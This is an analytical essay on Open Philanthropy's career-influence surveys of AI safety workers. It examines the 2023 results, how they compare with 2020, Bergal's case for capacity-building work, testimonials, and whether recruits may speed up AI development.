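The gap in points is therefore poor evidence of untapped potential, because the groups' ages alone could explain much of it. MIT's high rate of respondents is a better reason to try a stronger group there, since it at least shows that many MIT students were interested. To find out whether such a group makes a difference, a funder would need to compare how many students enter the field before and after the group starts, including students who never join the group.

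## The 2023 results, the change since 2020 and the argument built on them

In 2023 Open Philanthropy again asked respondents to name, without a list, the four influences that had mattered most to their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the number of people who named each of the common ones. These had more than ten mentions:

| Influence | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
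| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" | 22 | 7% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| EA Forum | 11 | 3% |

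MacAskill and Ord are philosophers who helped found EA. Redwood Research, which works on technical AI safety, had nine mentions, as did FHI and the blogger Scott Alexander. Ten other entries had five to seven mentions each. The team sorted the answers by hand into groups that Bergal called somewhat subjective. Bergal did not define "broad group", which may mean city and national groups.

If every respondent named four things, the published entries cover about a third of the roughly 1,300 answers. The rest included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity".

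### The 60% figure

According to Bergal, 60% of respondents, or about 197 people, named at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding. University groups, 80,000 Hours and the conferences were mentioned 186 times in total, and some respondents probably named more than one of these, so smaller projects must have contributed too.

A respondent counted towards the 60% if at least one of their four answers was a funded project. If nobody named more than one, funded projects made up about 15% of all answers. The true share is probably higher, but Bergal did not publish it.

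The 60% figure also depends on how much of the field the team funds. A funder that supports most student groups and conferences will get a high figure whenever people credit them, even if those projects could have found the money elsewhere. Some projects may also have helped respondents before the team started funding them. The figure is therefore better evidence that the team funds things people in the field value than that the help they received depended on its grants.

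In its career guide, 80,000 Hours writes that "over 60%" of the people surveyed cited a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. Bergal's figure was 60%, and it covered only projects that the team funded. The guide's wording could still be correct, since some people may have named only projects with other funders. The larger problem is that the guide omits the year of the survey, how the funder found respondents, and Bergal's warning that the data mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. Someone reading it in 2026 would naturally take the figure as current.

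80,000 Hours was also the second most common answer counted in the 60%. As part of its capacity-building work, Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended two grants totaling $4.25 million to 80,000 Hours that October.

### Answers with and without a list

Another part of the 2023 questionnaire asked about many influences by name, and then asked respondents to choose their top four from those. Lightcone Infrastructure published some of the results, rounded to the nearest five. They can be set beside Bergal's counts:

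| Influence | Without a list | With a list | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 | 1.9 times |
| University groups | 82 | 90 | 1.1 times |
| EA Global and EAGx | 38 | 70 | 1.8 times |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 60 | 4.3 times |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 45 | 1.2 times |
| LessWrong | 12 | 40 | 3.3 times |

Most counts should rise when respondents are given a list, because partners and personality traits no longer take up any of the four places. But the counts rose very unevenly. University groups ranked first without a list, 80,000 Hours ranked first with one, and Open Philanthropy gained the most. The same pattern appeared in 2020, so it is unlikely to be due to who happened to answer.

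The ranking of projects by mentions per dollar depends heavily on which survey question is used. Lightcone divided the counts from the question with a list by each project's approximate spending and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for itself, 6.4 for 80,000 Hours, 5 for university groups and 3.6 for the conferences. It called this "an abuse of numbers". With the same spending figures but the counts from the question without a list, university groups come first with about 4.6, followed by 80,000 Hours with 3.4. Lightcone and the conferences get about 2 each, so Lightcone drops from first place to roughly joint last.

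Results also depend on whom a survey reaches. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% called it the most influential resource for their careers and 7% said this of CEA, a ratio of almost nine to one. When Open Philanthropy asked respondents without showing them a list, 66 named 80,000 Hours and at most 44 named CEA or its conferences, a ratio of about 1.5 to one. The questions were different, but much of the difference between the ratios probably comes from 80,000 Hours surveying its own users.

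### What changed after 2020

When respondents answered without a list to choose from, they named groups and 80,000 Hours most often in both rounds. Most other comparisons are difficult, partly because Open Philanthropy published each answer's share of all listings for 2020 but the share of respondents who gave it for 2023. In 2023, 82 people named university groups. They were 25% of respondents, but if everyone gave four answers, they supplied only about 6% of the total. Comparing the 25% with a share of listings from 2020 would show a large rise caused entirely by the change of units.

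The wording may also have changed. The 2020 question was about what had most increased the good respondents expected to do, whereas Bergal describes the 2023 question as one about their career trajectories. The same person might answer the two differently, for example by naming a supportive parent for one and a job offer for the other.

The results for conferences can be roughly compared across the two surveys. In 2020 Open Philanthropy counted conferences under CEA, which fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents (less than 8%) named. In 2023, 12% named the conferences, and adding everyone who named CEA would bring the figure to 13% at most. The increase may mean that the conferences became more useful, but Open Philanthropy also found some of its 2023 respondents through capacity-building organisations, whose contacts are probably more likely than others to attend conferences.

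FHI and CFAR were both in the unweighted top five in 2020. In 2023, FHI had nine mentions and CFAR was not among the published entries, all of which had at least five. FHI may have declined because its university had stopped it from hiring and raising money. But few people had named either organisation in 2020, so chance may explain much of the change.

The results for the newer programmes are easier to interpret, because respondents could not have named them in 2020. Seven people named Redwood's bootcamps in machine learning and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Six named SERI MATS, now called MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, and six named the Atlas Fellowship for talented teenagers. Five named an online introductory course on AI safety. At most 24 people, or 7% of respondents, named any of these. That is a respectable number for programmes only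 a year or two old, but it is weak evidence of how good they are now. The survey could only have covered the first few cohorts of MATS, which has since become one of the funder's biggest grantees.

### Bergal's argument

Bergal used the surveys to argue that many of the people AI safety organisations are now hiring for technical and policy work would do more good by founding capacity-building organisations or joining them early.

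The argument starts with a simple comparison. Someone could spend a short time doing AI safety work, or spend that time getting an equally talented friend to do such work for a whole career. The second option nearly doubles what the person achieves in a lifetime. But it only works if people can influence each other's careers on purpose, and one might expect career choices to be too chaotic for that. Bergal offered the surveys as evidence that they are not. Written out, the reasoning is roughly:

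1. People in the field name capacity-building programmes among the main influences on their careers.
2. So these programmes changed what people did, and organisers can bring about such changes deliberately.
3. Similar programmes still have this effect.
4. An additional person would do more good by running such programmes than by doing research or policy work.

There is good evidence that people credit these programmes, though the 60% may be too high. Respondents knew who was asking, and organisations that Open Philanthropy funded supplied some of their names. Suppose those organisations supplied half the names, and 80% of the people they named credited a funded project, compared with 40% of everyone else. The survey would then report 60%. This problem weakens the evidence, but even 40% would be impressive.

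It is much harder to tell whether the programmes changed what people did. A respondent can call a student group one of the four most important influences on their career even if they would probably have entered the field without it. The 2020 questionnaire included a question about whether another event would have had a similar effect, but Bergal's post includes no answers to a question of this kind from 2023.

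Some influences may only have made a career start sooner. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, credited a grant and a fellowship, but expected he would probably have reached the field anyway, more slowly. Catherine Brewer, who also works there, estimated that knowing people in Oxford who thought about AI safety had saved perhaps six months. The comparison with persuading a friend assumes a whole extra career. Six months is about one-eightieth of a 40-year career, although it could be worth much more if the next few years are unusually important.

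80,000 Hours made a similar calculation for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work on AI safety full-time. 80,000 Hours reasoned that if the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot was responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% was an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual figure. The estimate depends almost entirely on this number, and would be ten careers at 1% and 500 at 50%.

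BlueDot's totals at least include people who took a course and then did something else. Bergal wrote that some programmes that are easy to run "reliably" influence careers, but a survey of people who are in the field or likely to enter it cannot show how reliable a programme is. 80,000 Hours thinks one bad impression rarely puts someone off AI safety for good, but admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

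Bergal also thought that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, and that newcomers now often encounter AI safety directly. Bergal still expected groups, events, courses and good writing to have large effects. That is plausible, since meeting people who already do the work probably helps newcomers whether or not they have heard of EA. But it is a judgment about the present, which a 2023 survey cannot confirm.

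One commenter under Bergal's post thought that perhaps half of the people who started working on AI safety in the following year would always be worse at AI research than the best AI systems. If so, recruiting beginners for research becomes less useful as AI improves. Another commenter replied that most of the value of people in the field comes from other work, such as helping others understand the risks.

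### Capacity-building or direct work?

Even if capacity-building works, it may not be the best use of another talented person's time. Bergal had no rigorous way to compare it with direct work and relied on intuition, including that of colleagues and people at Redwood. They generally supported capacity-building, with some reservations. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, did not know how many recent hires could start or lead a capacity-building organisation, but thought those who could should seriously consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, put more emphasis on researchers spending part of their time on capacity-building.

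The surveys are of limited help here because they cover programmes that already exist. Even if the first student group at Harvard did a great deal of good, the next group, at a university with fewer interested students, may do much less.

Hiring data are more relevant. 80,000 Hours reported an estimate from two capacity-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that about 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of a policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. These data suggest that capacity-building organisations do lack staff, and they do not depend on anyone's memory of what influenced them. The evidence would be stronger with figures on how hard research organisations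 find it to hire.

### The testimonials

Bergal could not publish the written survey answers and instead asked nine people who seemed to be doing valuable work how they had come to do it. The AI model Claude summarised eight of their stories, and Bergal published each summary alongside the person's own account of what had mattered most.

Bergal acknowledged choosing favourable cases. Two of the nine people worked at Coefficient Giving, and three others had worked for projects it funded (MATS, 80,000 Hours and The Curve, an AI conference). Nine success stories cannot show how often programmes work. But Bergal asked about influences that had made a difference, and the answers illustrate how a programme can change someone's plans.

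Personal contact was important in most of the stories. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, credited students in Harvard's AI safety group with reminding him to apply for things and making sure he "didn't get lost along the way". Adam Kaufman joined the same group, met Shlegeris at a retreat and later got a job at Redwood. He thought he probably wouldn't have got the job without a conversation he had with Shlegeris in a hot tub.

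Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and later studied machine learning in order to work on AI safety. A personal grant also helped, by removing his worries about whether the work was financially responsible. He then joined MATS, where he developed the plan for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and found its first members. Hobbhahn said that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". This is a strong claim about MATS's role in founding Apollo, but it doesn't show that MATS recruited him to the field, because he had already been preparing for years.

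The stories also show how hard it is to divide the credit. Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's fan fiction at 14, attended ESPR at 17 or 18, joined the EA group at Cambridge and then had a call with 80,000 Hours. He did three internships before Anthropic offered him a job. He already knew some of the people 80,000 Hours introduced him to, but had not had the initiative to contact them. If each of these steps was necessary, a survey could correctly credit each of them with his career, but adding up their effects would count him several times.

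### Recruits who speed up AI

The surveys measured influence on careers, not whether the resulting work did any good. In the 2023 percentages, a respondent who credits a student group and now makes AI models more powerful counts as much as one who makes them safer. Seven respondents named FTXF, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, among their top four influences. Bergal cited the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, as an example of the substantial harm that has come from groups concerned with global catastrophic risks.

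One commenter argued that, loosely speaking, earlier efforts to interest people in these risks had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies count, the commenter wrote, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good. People who favour capacity-building sometimes cite the same connection as a success. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, told donors that ideas from LessWrong had clearly influenced leaders at at least four of the five biggest AI companies. It also thought that its wider community had probably done about as much harm as good, and that the overall effect was unclear.

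Bergal replied that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophes. Without that movement, Bergal thought, AI might have arrived a little later, but people would have been less aware of the risks and less able to prepare. Bergal also argued that new programmes would speed up AI much less than earlier ones had, because so many other people and so much other money are now involved.

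The argument about new programmes is more convincing than the one about the past. A few extra engineers make little difference to an industry this large, but they could have mattered to a company with 20 employees. The argument about the past depends on what would have happened if nobody had worried about AI early on, and Bergal presented it as an intuition.

Career data from MATS offer some support for Bergal's view of new programmes. One commenter cited an analysis in which 49% of alumni were working on AI alignment or control and 1.4% on making AI more capable, a ratio of 35 to one. Another, apparently from MATS, put the ratio at eight to one, but thought a programme could do as much good as harm with one new safety researcher for every hundred people it sent into capabilities work. Both ratios are far above that threshold. However, a third commenter warned that some safety research makes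 today's models more useful and so speeds up their development, an effect that counting alumni by job title would miss.
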